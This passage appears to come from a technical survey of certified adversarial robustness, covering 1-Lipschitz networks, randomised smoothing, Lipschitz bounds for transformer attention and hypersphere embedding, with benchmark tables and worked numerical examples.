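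On CIFAR-100, the median guaranteed radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the unlimited reward and 0.284 with logit annealing. On CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with logit annealing in a small network lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 77.5% to 76.9% but raised certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6%.

### Certified accuracy on small images

Hu and colleagues collected CIFAR-10 results for networks trained without artificially generated images. The last three columns show certified robust accuracy (%) at each ℓ2 radius. LiResNet is a residual network trained with a penalty on its Lipschitz constant, and BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network of block reflector layers.

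| Network | Parameters | No attack | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| Almost-orthogonal (2022) | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, small (2026) | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
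| LipNeXt, large (2026) | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

Between 2021 and 2026, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by about 12 points. The almost-orthogonal network from 2022 still has the best result at 108/255, but it makes the most mistakes on unmodified images. Quadrupling the size of LipNeXt raised its accuracy at 0 and 36/255 but lowered it at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset.

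The formula that enforces the constraint seems to account for little of the progress. In 2024, Prach and colleagues compared the memory use, speed and certified accuracy of 1-Lipschitz layers. According to Brau and colleagues, the comparison showed that a built-in skip connection helps, but they decline to name a best layer because the choice depends on the radius and the available computing power.

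Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the same overall design and trained each version with their new loss and 4 million generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The lowest-scoring network had only two layers of the kind being tested, because that kind used so much memory, while the best had twelve.

Generated images made a larger difference, raising BRONet from 70.6% to 78.3%. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. Generated images also let LipNeXt benefit from greater size. With 512 million parameters, it reached 92.7% accuracy on unmodified images and certified 81.7% at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

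### Scaling to ImageNet

Critics of 1-Lipschitz networks have pointed to their poor results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with 1 and 2 billion parameters, using a separate network for each radius. The pairs of figures below are accuracy on unmodified images followed by certified robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Network | Parameters | Trained for 36/255 | Trained for radius 1 |
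|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

The 8-point gain at radius 1 was measured against a network about 40 times smaller, so it does not isolate the effect of the new design. The gain also comes from classifying many more images correctly, not from certifying a larger share of them: LiResNet certified about three quarters of the images it got right, and the larger LipNeXt just over half. At radius 36/255, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt, trained without generated images, leads BRONet trained with them by only half a point.

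The scaling experiments give better evidence for the design. On 400 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 2,048 and then 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 26.2% and then 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers helped less, and certified accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 layers. Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks had gained little from being made larger.

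LipNeXt also trains quickly for its size, because it consists mainly of matrix multiplications and works with 16-bit numbers. On one machine with eight H100 processors, a pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt with 1 billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million.

The radii are still small. A change of length 1, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, alters each value by 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one of the 255 steps in which digital images usually store brightness. An attacker could also concentrate the same change in a few pixels, where it would be easier to see.

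### Checking the guarantees

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the share of images that are robust, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. Lai and colleagues measured both for a medium-sized BRONet on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation radius of 36/255, it certified 69.9% of the images and classified 76.1% correctly under AutoAttack. At 108/255, the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%. The difference is the share of images for which AutoAttack found no adversarial example but robustness was not certified.

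An ℓ2 guarantee gives much weaker protection against ℓ∞ attacks. The large BRONet classified 68.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, but only 21.0% with 8/255. Networks designed to certify robustness to ℓ∞ changes scored about 35% at the larger budget, but their accuracy on unmodified images was about 50%, compared with BRONet's 81.6%.

The proof also assumes that the software implements the mathematics correctly. Boissin and colleagues tested published components and found an activation function with a Lipschitz constant of √2 instead of 1. Ten such activations in a row would raise the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant from 1 to 32, and the guaranteed radii would have to shrink by a factor of 32.

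Brau and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which researchers found exploitable flaws in the original code for globally robust networks. The code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, yet adversarial examples existed within that radius. Brau and colleagues add that LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic makes its Lipschitz constant depend on rounding errors throughout training.

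### Randomised smoothing

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the two leading approaches to ℓ2 guarantees. Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a more stable one by adding Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and taking a majority vote. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most likely classes under noise, the guaranteed radius is

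(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz guarantee, since the noise limits how fast Ψ⁻¹(p_A) can change to 1/σ, whatever the original classifier does. Smoothing therefore works with designs that have no useful Lipschitz bound of their own. Its cost comes at prediction time, because the software has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Hu and colleagues put this at thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, with a small chance, typically below 0.1%, of certifying an image wrongly. A 1-Lipschitz network needs one pass and has no such sampling error.

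### Attention and transformers

Transformers, the design behind most large language models and many image classifiers, do not fit this scheme easily. They split the input into tokens, such as word fragments or image patches, and use attention to mix information between them. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. Standard attention takes the dot product of a token's query with every key, turns the results into weights with softmax, and returns the weighted average of the values. A change in the input changes both the values and the weights, and its effect on the weights grows with the magnitude of the token vectors.

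An example with three one-dimensional tokens, 0, c and −c, shows that the slope of dot-product self-attention has no upper limit. Each token serves as its own query, key and value. The first token's dot products are all zero, so its three weights are equal and its output is 0. If the first token moves to a small value q, its weights on c and −c become roughly (1 + qc)/3 and (1 − qc)/3, and its output is about q(1 + 2c²)/3. The slope is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100.

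Dot-product attention therefore has no global Lipschitz constant. It does have a finite one if the inputs stay within a fixed distance of zero, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) reports from earlier work. Pixel values are bounded, so the lack of a global constant doesn't rule out certifying an image classifier. But a guarantee needs a small constant, and the constant for bounded inputs can be very large.

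One early replacement for dot-product attention scores each query-key pair by negative squared distance. This makes attention Lipschitz, but the bound grows with the number of tokens. LipsFormer (2023) uses a scaled cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides each token by its standard deviation and so can amplify without limit as that deviation approaches zero.

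*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) keeps a form of dot-product attention and limits the size of its inputs. It proves a bound of max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)) for queries q, keys k and values v, in the norm it uses. The bound is 1 if all three have norm 1, and 100 if they have norm 10. Since one change to the input can affect the query, key and value together, the method also divides the output by 3.

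*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) introduces a transformer that is 1-Lipschitz in the query when the other tokens stay fixed, regardless of how many there are. Its Lipschitz constant for changes to the other tokens is finite but need not be 1. An attacker who alters a whole image changes all the tokens at once, so the query bound alone cannot certify the prediction.

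These results establish bounds but have not yet produced strong certified classifiers. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and considered Lipschitz constraints on transformers more useful for stabilising training than for certification. LipNeXt, the largest of the certified networks, adapts the overall layout of LiResNet and uses fixed shifts instead of attention to mix information between positions.

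## Putting features and class weights on a sphere

Hypersphere methods mostly change only the last step of a network, which compares the feature vector with one weight vector per class. Feature normalisation divides the feature vector by its length, and class-weight normalisation does the same to each class's weight vector. Both limit how large the features or logits can become, but not how fast they change with the input.

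### Origins in face recognition

Face verification systems decide whether two photographs show the same person by comparing their feature vectors. This works best when one person's feature vectors lie close together, but ordinary softmax training does not directly encourage that. It can also lower the loss by lengthening feature vectors that already point the right way, which spreads each class out along a ray from the origin.

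In 2017, several groups removed length from the comparison. *Learning Inward Scaled Hypersphere Embedding* (Janjua, Nawaz and colleagues, 2018) compares three of their methods. L2-softmax normalises only the features, SphereFace normalises only the class weights, and NormFace normalises both. SphereFace also has an angular margin. Let θ₁ be the angle between a feature and its own class vector, and θ₂ the angle between the feature and another class's vector. In training, the feature counts as correctly classified only if cos(mθ₁) > cos θ₂. With m = 2, a feature 50° from the other class's vector must lie within 25° of its own. A later method, CosFace, subtracts a fixed amount from the cosine for the correct class.

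### The compactness argument

In *Improving Network Robustness against Adversarial Attacks with Compact Convolution*, Ranjan, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2017) proposed L2-softmax, which keeps features on a sphere, as a defence. The features of an ordinary network can lie anywhere, so a small change to an image may move its feature a long way. Ranjan and colleagues argue that an attacked feature has less room to move on a sphere and is less likely to cross a class boundary. They add that training on a sphere draws features of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

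L2-softmax computes the logits as

W(αz/‖z‖) + b

where z is the feature vector, W holds the class weights, b holds one bias per class and α is the radius of the sphere. With α = 10, the features (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (6, 8).

The radius of the sphere matters little by itself, because the class weights can compensate for it. A radius of 10 with weights W gives the same products as a radius of 1 with weights 10W. Janjua and colleagues divided their normalised features by 100, which gives a sphere of radius 0.01, and still trained working classifiers. Shrinking the sphere limits how far a feature can move, but it also brings the class boundaries closer by the same factor.

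### Normalising every patch

Ranjan and colleagues wanted compact features throughout the network, so they designed a convolution that normalises each patch of its input before applying the kernel. For a patch x, compact convolution computes

Wᵀ · αx/(‖x‖ + δ)

where δ = 0.01 prevents division by zero and α is a single number that each layer learns. Overlapping patches share most of their values, so normalising each one separately would waste computation. The software instead runs an ordinary convolution without a bias. In parallel, it squares the input values, adds them up over each patch with a kernel of ones, and takes the square root to get the patch's length. It then divides the first result by this length plus δ, multiplies by α and adds the bias. In a fully connected layer, the whole input vector counts as one patch, so a network built this way also normalises its final features.

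Ranjan and colleagues also examined the singular values of the trained weights. In the second fully connected layer, the networks with normalised features had fewer large singular values than an ordinary network, and the rest decreased faster. They took this as a sign that the layer suppresses directions an attacker could use. But a layer's largest singular value determines how much it can amplify a change, so shrinking the others does not lower that limit. Parseval training, which also aims at robustness, instead pulls the singular values together.

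### The square-root argument

Ranjan and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for robustness, based on the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues. In that model, a small change to each of n inputs can change the score by an amount proportional to n. Normalisation divides the score by the length of the input vector. If the average input value has size p, that length is roughly p√n, so the change in the normalised score grows only with √n.

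However, the division shrinks the clean score by the same factor. In the earlier MNIST example, 784 weights of ±0.1 turn a shift of 0.01 per pixel into a score change of 0.784. If the image has length 8.4 and a clean score of 0.5, the attack moves the score from 0.5 to −0.284 without normalisation, and from about 0.060 to −0.034 with it. The attack succeeds with the same budget in both cases, because normalisation divides both the clean score and the perturbation's effect by 8.4.

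### Why a fixed network keeps its labels

The same cancellation applies to the final features of any network without a bias in its last layer. Feature normalisation divides every logit for a given input by the same positive number, ‖z‖, so the order of the logits stays the same. Adding feature normalisation to a trained network without changing its weights therefore leaves every predicted label unchanged. The network has the same adversarial examples, at the same distances from the original inputs.

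A bias breaks this equivalence. Suppose the gap between two logits is w·z + b, with w = (1, 0) and b = −2. For z = (3, 4), the gap is 1. Normalising z to length 1 changes the gap to 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, so the label changes. Normalising the class weights can also change labels, because it divides each logit by a different number. With class vectors (3, 0) and (1, 1) and the feature (1, 1), the logits are 3 and 2, so the first class has the higher logit. After normalisation, the cosines are 0.71 and 1, so the second class has the higher cosine.

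Neither kind of change favours robust labels over fragile ones, so any real gain in robustness must come from how normalisation alters training. An apparent gain can also come from the attack, since normalisation changes the size and direction of the loss gradient even where it does not change the label. This matters for Ranjan and colleagues' finding that, under the single-step FGSM attack on MNIST, normalising only the last layer's input helped more than normalising any other single layer's input.

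### Hypersphere embedding in adversarial training

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, normalise both the features and the class weights and remove the bias. The logit for class k is then cos θₖ, where θₖ is the angle between the feature and that class's weight vector. The training loss is

cross-entropy(softmax(s · (cos θ − m·e_y)), y)

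Here cos θ is the vector of logits, e_y marks the correct class as before, s is a scale and m is the angular margin.

Without the scale s, the probabilities would be too even. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so with ten classes softmax could give the correct class a probability of at most 45%, even if its cosine were 1 and all the others were −1. Training would keep adjusting the network to fit examples it had already learned perfectly. Pang and colleagues used s = 15 on CIFAR-10 and s = 10 on ImageNet, which lets the probability come very close to 1.

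They set the margin m to 0.2. Suppose the correct class has a cosine of 0.8, one other class has 0.65, and the rest are low enough to ignore. With s = 15 and no margin, the correct class gets a probability of 90%. Subtracting the margin lowers its cosine to 0.6 and its probability to 32%, so training keeps increasing the gap between the two cosines. The network does not subtract the margin at prediction time.

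This loss has the same form as the one Prach and Lampert later used for 1-Lipschitz networks, with 1/s as the temperature. The margin gives a certified radius in those networks, but not in Pang and colleagues' network, because their method does not limit how fast the angles change with the input.

The method can be used with existing forms of adversarial training, including TRADES. Angular logits replace the ordinary ones both in the search for adversarial examples and in the weight update, while the margin applies only in the update. The method adds little computation. Thirty passes through CIFAR-10 with a fast form of adversarial training took 11.48 minutes with the method and 11.38 without it.

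### Four claimed benefits

Pang and colleagues argue that normalising the features makes the attacks used in training more efficient. In an ordinary network without a bias, the gap between the logits of the true class y and a rival j is

‖W_y − W_j‖ · ‖z‖ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between z and W_y − W_j. Following the gradient of this gap changes both the length of z and its angle, but only the angle determines which class wins. Pang and colleagues regard the effort spent on length as wasted. To check this, they attacked an ordinarily trained network with two steps of PGD, and accuracy fell to 34% when the attack used normalised features and to 50% when it did not.

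Shortening the feature can still help the attack, because a step of a given size can turn a short vector through a larger angle than a long one. Suppose the feature is the input itself, (3, 4), and W_y − W_j is (1, 0), so the boundary is where the first coordinate is zero. Following the ordinary gradient takes the attack straight to the boundary, 3 units away, while following the gradient of the cosine takes it along (−0.8, 0.6), which reaches the boundary after 3.75 units. Whether normalisation helps the attack therefore depends on how the network maps inputs to features.

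Training on a more efficient attack also does not necessarily make a network more robust. *Angular Gradient Sign Method* (2025) studies hyperbolic networks, which place their features in a curved space, and finds that changes in the features' angle account for most of an attack's effect. Training on examples that maximise the change in angle improved robustness only modestly, and it reduced accuracy on unmodified images more than training on FGSM examples did.

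Normalising features also helps with hard examples. An ordinary network can keep lowering its loss on easy examples by lengthening their features, and the resulting gradients can outweigh those from hard examples. Normalisation prevents this, and an example contributes less to training as its cosine approaches 1. Pang and colleagues found that the ratio of training gradients from adversarial examples to those from their clean counterparts was higher with hypersphere embedding, which supports their account of how training changes.

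The cosine, however, gives too little weight to the hardest examples. Its slope with respect to φ is −sin φ, which is steepest at 90°, on the boundary. An adversarial example well past the boundary, at 150°, gets only half as much weight. Pang and colleagues therefore tried using −θ as the logit instead of cos θ, which makes the slope the same at every angle. This worked better with methods that train only on adversarial examples, but not with TRADES, which also trains on clean ones.

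Class-weight normalisation is meant to deal with imbalance between classes. Untargeted attacks, which can aim for any wrong class, usually push an image towards a similar one, so pictures of dogs tend to be misclassified as cats rather than planes. Classes with more examples, or easier ones, tend to have longer weight vectors. Misclassified adversarial examples also pull the true class's weight vector towards that of the wrongly predicted class, in both length and direction, which makes the weights oscillate during training. Normalisation fixes the lengths, so the model learns only the directions.

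The angular margin should leave more space between classes, much as a support vector machine maximises the gap on either side of its boundary. The margin makes most sense when the feature and class weight vectors have fixed length, since the network could otherwise satisfy it by scaling up its logits.

The results of testing each component separately fit this last point better than the earlier ones. Against a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, normalising only the features raised the accuracy of adversarial training by half a percentage point, normalising only the class weights added nothing, and normalising both added five points. The arguments about efficient attacks and hard examples both concern feature normalisation, so they explain little of the gain by themselves. Fixing the length of only one vector may help so little because the other can grow to replace the lost scale.

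### Regularising the angles directly

Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations*, keep the angular logits and the scale of 15 but set the margin to zero. They add two penalties to the adversarial training loss:

0.55 · (θ′_y)² + 0.48 · (1/K) Σᵢ max cos(Wᵢ, Wⱼ) over j ≠ i

In the first penalty, θ′_y is the angle, in radians, between the feature of an adversarial example and the correct class vector. The squared angle is 0.27 at 30° and 1.10 at 60°. Its slope grows with the angle, so this penalty has the strongest effect on the examples that the attack has moved furthest, whereas the slope of the cosine becomes shallower beyond 90°.

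The second penalty is the average cosine between each of the K class vectors and its nearest neighbour. Lowering it spreads the vectors out. The idea comes from the Tammes problem of placing points on a sphere so that the closest pair is as far apart as possible. Unlike Pang and colleagues' margin, which separates an example from the closest wrong class, this penalty spaces all the class vectors without using any examples.

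With K classes and enough feature dimensions, the class vectors are furthest apart when every pair has a cosine of −1/(K − 1). That is an angle of 96.4° for ten classes and 90.6° for 100. A feature that points exactly along its class vector is then about 48° from the nearest boundary with ten classes and about 45° with 100. In Fakorede and colleagues' tests, the penalty on θ′_y helped more against the stronger attacks, and the spacing penalty helped more against PGD.

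### Class centres and prototypes

Related methods give each class a centre in feature space and pull its features towards that point. Pang and other colleagues proposed the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss in 2020. It fixes the centres before training, gives them equal length and places them as far apart as possible. Training then minimises half the squared distance between each feature and the centre μ_y of its class:

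½‖z − μ_y‖²

A low loss keeps the features near ten fixed centres on a sphere, though they do not have to lie on it. Because the loss measures distance from these centres, making a feature vector longer than its centre does not lower the loss.

Aamir Mustafa and colleagues' prototype conformity loss (2019) learns the centres during training. At several depths in the network, it pulls each feature towards the centre of its class, pushes it away from the other centres and pushes the centres apart. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) uses a single vector as both the centre of a class and its weight vector. The features therefore gather around the same directions that determine the logits, much as in Fakorede and colleagues' first penalty.

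Other methods compare examples with each other rather than with a centre. Pang and colleagues describe earlier work that added a triplet loss to adversarial training. The loss requires the feature of an adversarial example to be closer, by a fixed amount, to a clean example of the same class than to one of another class. Pang and colleagues object that choosing the triplets takes a lot of computation and can introduce biases between classes.

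*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness through Multi-Objective Representation Learning* (2024) instead penalises the angle between the features of an image and its adversarial version. The paper argues that minimising this penalty prevents small perturbations from meaningfully changing the angle. But the penalty covers only the perturbations that the training attack finds, a weakness it shares with the KL penalties of VAT and TRADES.

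Pulling clean training features towards a centre is even weaker evidence of smoothness. A network can map every training image to the right point and still change its output abruptly between those images. For example, the function sigmoid(1,000x) sends nearly every input to a value close to 0 or 1, but its slope at zero is 250.

### The Jacobian of normalisation

Normalisation itself can make a network more sensitive. The Jacobian of z/‖z‖ is

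(I − ẑẑᵀ)/‖z‖, where ẑ = z/‖z‖

A small change along z has no effect, and a small change at right angles to z is multiplied by 1/‖z‖. The spectral norm of the Jacobian is therefore 1/‖z‖, which is 0.1 for a feature of length 10 and 100 for a feature of length 0.01. If a feature moves from (0.01, 0) to (−0.01, 0), a distance of 0.02, its normalised version moves from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), a distance of 2.

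Since z can be arbitrarily short, this function has no global Lipschitz constant. Neither does the layer normalisation used in transformers, although *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) proves that its outputs are never larger than √d, where d is the number of entries. The outputs are therefore compact in Ranjan and colleagues' sense, but the ratio of output change to input change has no upper limit.

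Most software adds a small constant ε to the denominator, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite but not small. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) gives the Lipschitz constant as √(D/ε) times the largest learned scale factor, where D is the number of entries. With D = 1,024, ε = 10⁻⁶ and scale factors of 1, it is 32,000. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) uses ε to avoid assuming that the inputs to normalisation stay away from zero. That is enough for a proof that only needs a finite Lipschitz constant, but one this large would give a guaranteed radius too small to be useful.

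The alternative is to assume that every vector has length at least r, which gives normalisation to unit length a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. *ModHiFi* (2025) justifies this assumption for language models by measuring the shortest vectors that reach each normalisation layer on 100 text samples. Ordinary samples only weakly support a claim about attacks, because an attacker can search for inputs that produce shorter vectors.

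*Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) studies networks in which each layer has its own training objective, and argues that projecting the features onto a hypersphere makes them stable without explicit regularisation. The paper notes that the cosine between a unit feature and a fixed unit vector is 1-Lipschitz, but this bound applies only after normalisation. Normalising a feature vector z can still amplify a change by a factor of 1/‖z‖.

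Trained features may be far from zero. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports an average length of 907 before the final layer normalisation in a small vision transformer trained on MNIST. Normalising such a vector to length 1 would shrink changes by a factor of about 900. But a long feature vector does not show that the network is insensitive to its input, because the earlier layers may have amplified changes by just as much. For example, multiplying the features by 1,000 makes both their length and their response to the input 1,000 times larger, so the normalised features stay the same.

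The useful measure is how far a feature can move, relative to its length, before it reaches a class boundary. With ten evenly spaced class vectors, a feature that points exactly at its own class vector must move 0.745 times its length to reach a boundary. That distance is 7.45 for a feature of length 10 and 0.00745 for one of length 0.01. Normalisation does not limit how far a small change in the image moves the feature, so the earlier layers or training must provide that limit.

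### Blank patches in compact convolution

Compact convolution has the same problem in every layer. The patch normaliser αx/(‖x‖ + δ) is steepest at x = 0, where its slope is α/δ in every direction. With δ = 0.01, it can therefore amplify a change by a factor of up to 100α before the convolution weights are applied. For a patch of length 1 the factor is at most 0.99α, so large amplification occurs only for patches close to zero.

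Such patches occur in ordinary images. Ranjan and colleagues subtract 0.5 from pixel values between 0 and 1, so a uniform mid-grey area becomes a patch of zeros. In the first layer, a 3 × 3 patch of a colour image has 27 values. If an attacker changes each by 8/255, which is too faint to notice, the change has length 0.163. The length of the normalised patch then rises from zero to 0.163α/0.173, or 0.94α, which is almost as long as the output for any patch with strong contrast.

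Overlapping patches can amplify the change further, and so can the kernel's weights, which the method does not constrain. A product bound for the whole network would multiply such factors over all the layers. This rules out a guarantee based on the normalisation alone, though it does not prove that compact networks are fragile on typical images.

### Unit rows and the spectral norm

Class-weight normalisation gives each row of the last weight matrix length 1, but the spectral norm of a matrix with k such rows can still be as high as √k, because the squares of its entries add up to k. It reaches this limit only when the matrix has rank one, meaning every row is the same vector or its negative. Ten identical class vectors give a spectral norm of 3.16, and 100 give 10.

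Spacing the vectors out lowers the spectral norm. For ten evenly spaced unit vectors, each pair has a dot product of −1/9, and the spectral norm is √(10/9), or about 1.05. Fakorede and colleagues designed their spacing penalty to separate the classes, but it therefore also pushes the last layer towards a low spectral norm.

Even without the penalty, unit class vectors limit how much the gap between two logits can change when the normalised feature moves. Before scaling by s, the gap is (W_y − W_j)·ẑ. Since W_y − W_j has length at most 2, moving the normalised feature by 0.1 changes the gap by at most 0.2. However, hypersphere embedding does not bound how far the normalised feature moves when an attacker changes the image.

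### Sphere-normalised networks since 2024

Recent work has extended normalisation from the last layer to whole networks, mainly to make training faster and more stable. Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, built a transformer in which the token vectors and the vectors that make up the weight matrices all have length 1. Each attention or feed-forward block proposes a new unit vector h_new, and the model moves its current vector h part of the way towards it:

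h ← Norm(h + a(h_new − h))

Norm rescales a vector to length 1, and a is a learned step size for each dimension. Language models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters needed 4 to 20 times fewer training steps than ordinary transformers to reach the same loss, with the largest reduction on long texts.

This update is less sensitive than normalisation in general. The learned steps averaged 20% to 37%, depending on the model and the type of block. If a is 0.25 in every dimension, the vector before rescaling has length at least 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so rescaling can at most double a change. But each block also normalises its own output to produce h_new, and the design sets no minimum length for that output before it is normalised. The weight matrices can also amplify changes, since a matrix made of 4,096 unit vectors with 1,024 entries each has a spectral norm between 2 and 64.

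Loshchilov and colleagues found that the attention matrices of nGPT had much lower condition numbers than those of an ordinary transformer. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, so a lower value means that a matrix scales different directions more evenly. A low condition number does not limit the largest singular value.

nGPT also has to scale its logits, as Pang and colleagues did, and it learns a separate scale for each token in the vocabulary. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) report that the average scale kept growing roughly logarithmically as they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens. They point out that the lengths of the output vectors play the same role in an ordinary transformer. Separate scales can change which token gets the highest logit, so they restore much of what class-weight normalisation removes.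 With an updated training method, a normalised 30-billion-parameter model, built partly from transformer layers, reached the same loss as its ordinary counterpart with about half as many training tokens.

Both papers evaluate training efficiency and loss, and the first also evaluates models on standard language tasks. Neither measures robustness to adversarial examples. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses the sphere to improve training, but for systems that learn from rewards while their data keep changing.

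Researchers who want a Lipschitz bound for a transformer have tended to remove normalisation instead. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* omits layer normalisation and calculates how much each block can lengthen the vectors passing through it. *LipsFormer* replaces layer normalisation with an operation that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

*QUEST* (2026) includes adversarial robustness among its tests of vision transformers, but it normalises only the keys in attention. Its results therefore concern a more stable form of attention rather than features and class weights on a sphere.

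CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, normalises both its image and text features. It classifies an image by comparing the cosines between the image's feature and the text features, which serve as class vectors. It still needs protection from adversarial examples. *AGC* (2026) adds a correction at prediction time by moving an attacked image's feature along the sphere towards the feature of an altered copy of that image.

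## Whether the three constraints limit the same quantity

Virtual adversarial training, spectral normalisation and hypersphere embedding all restrict how a classifier's outputs can vary, but they restrict different quantities in different places. The table compares them, with a separate column for 1-Lipschitz networks because their guarantees are much tighter than those of ordinary spectral normalisation.

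| | VAT | Spectral normalisation | 1-Lipschitz network | Hypersphere embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Change in the predicted probabilities | Spectral norm of each layer's weights | Change in the logits | Length of features and class weights |
| Where it applies | Near the training points | Everywhere | Everywhere | At the last layer |
| Norm | Usually ℓ2, on the input | ℓ2, at each layer | ℓ2, on the input | ℓ2, on the features only |
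| Labels | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for the angular margin |
| Extra training time | Up to 200% | 16% to 84% | Up to 13% for one efficient layer | About 1% |
| Guarantee | None | A radius if the layer norms are correct, but often a very small one | A radius of margin/√2 | None |

The training times have different baselines. Miyato and colleagues and Farnia and colleagues compared their methods with ordinary training, and Boissin and colleagues timed one orthogonal layer on ImageNet. Pang and colleagues added hypersphere embedding to a fast form of adversarial training, so their 1% is relative to a training time that already includes generating attacks.

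### One classifier at three scales

A linear classifier shows that one of these quantities can change greatly while another stays fixed. Let the score be w·x with w = (3, 4), and let the input be x = (1, 0.5). The score is 5 and w has length 5, so the decision boundary lies at distance 1 from x. Multiplying w by a positive number scales the score and the slope by the same factor, so the boundary does not move. The table compares the original classifier with two copies, one with its weights divided by 5 and the other with its weights multiplied by 10. Here p is the probability that a sigmoid assigns to the correct class.

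| | w divided by 5 | Original w | w multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Distance to the boundary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lipschitz constant, ‖w‖ | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| VAT's curvature, p(1 − p)‖w‖² | 0.197 | 0.166 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Length of the loss gradient, (1 − p)‖w‖ | 0.269 | 0.033 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Cosine between w and x | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.894 |

An attacker needs an ℓ2 perturbation of the same size to fool each of the three classifiers. Yet the largest classifier looks 50 times more fragile than the smallest when measured by its Lipschitz constant, and almost perfectly smooth when measured by VAT's curvature. The largest classifier's loss gradient is also close to zero, so a gradient attack can fail even though the adversarial examples are no further away.

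As the logits grow, VAT's curvature rises to about 0.44, when the score is 2.4, and then falls, so a network can lower it by shrinking its logits or by enlarging them. The exact KL penalty depends on whether its budget reaches past the boundary. With a budget of 2, which reaches past it, the largest possible KL divergence is 0.46, 4.9 and 50 for the three classifiers, in the order of the table, so the steepest one has the largest penalty. With a budget of 0.5, which stops short of the boundary, the values are 0.026, 0.055 and about 10⁻¹¹, so the steepest one has the smallest.

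Class-weight normalisation turns all three weight vectors into (0.6, 0.8). Feature normalisation also removes the length of x, which in this example affects the distance from the boundary. The points (0.1, 0.05), (1, 0.5) and (10, 5) all have a cosine of 0.894 with w, but their distances from the boundary are 0.1, 1 and 10.

### The ratio of margin to slope

In the linear example, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the slope. The guaranteed radius of a deep network, M/(√2·L), is a similar ratio. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) applies this ratio to temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's logits by a number T so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. This changes the probabilities but not the guaranteed radius, because M and L are both divided by T.

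Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, draw the stronger conclusion that being 1-Lipschitz does not by itself make a classifier robust. Any ordinary network has some Lipschitz constant L, and dividing its logits by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same labels, accuracy and adversarial examples. The constraint does not force the decision boundary to be simple either, since they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

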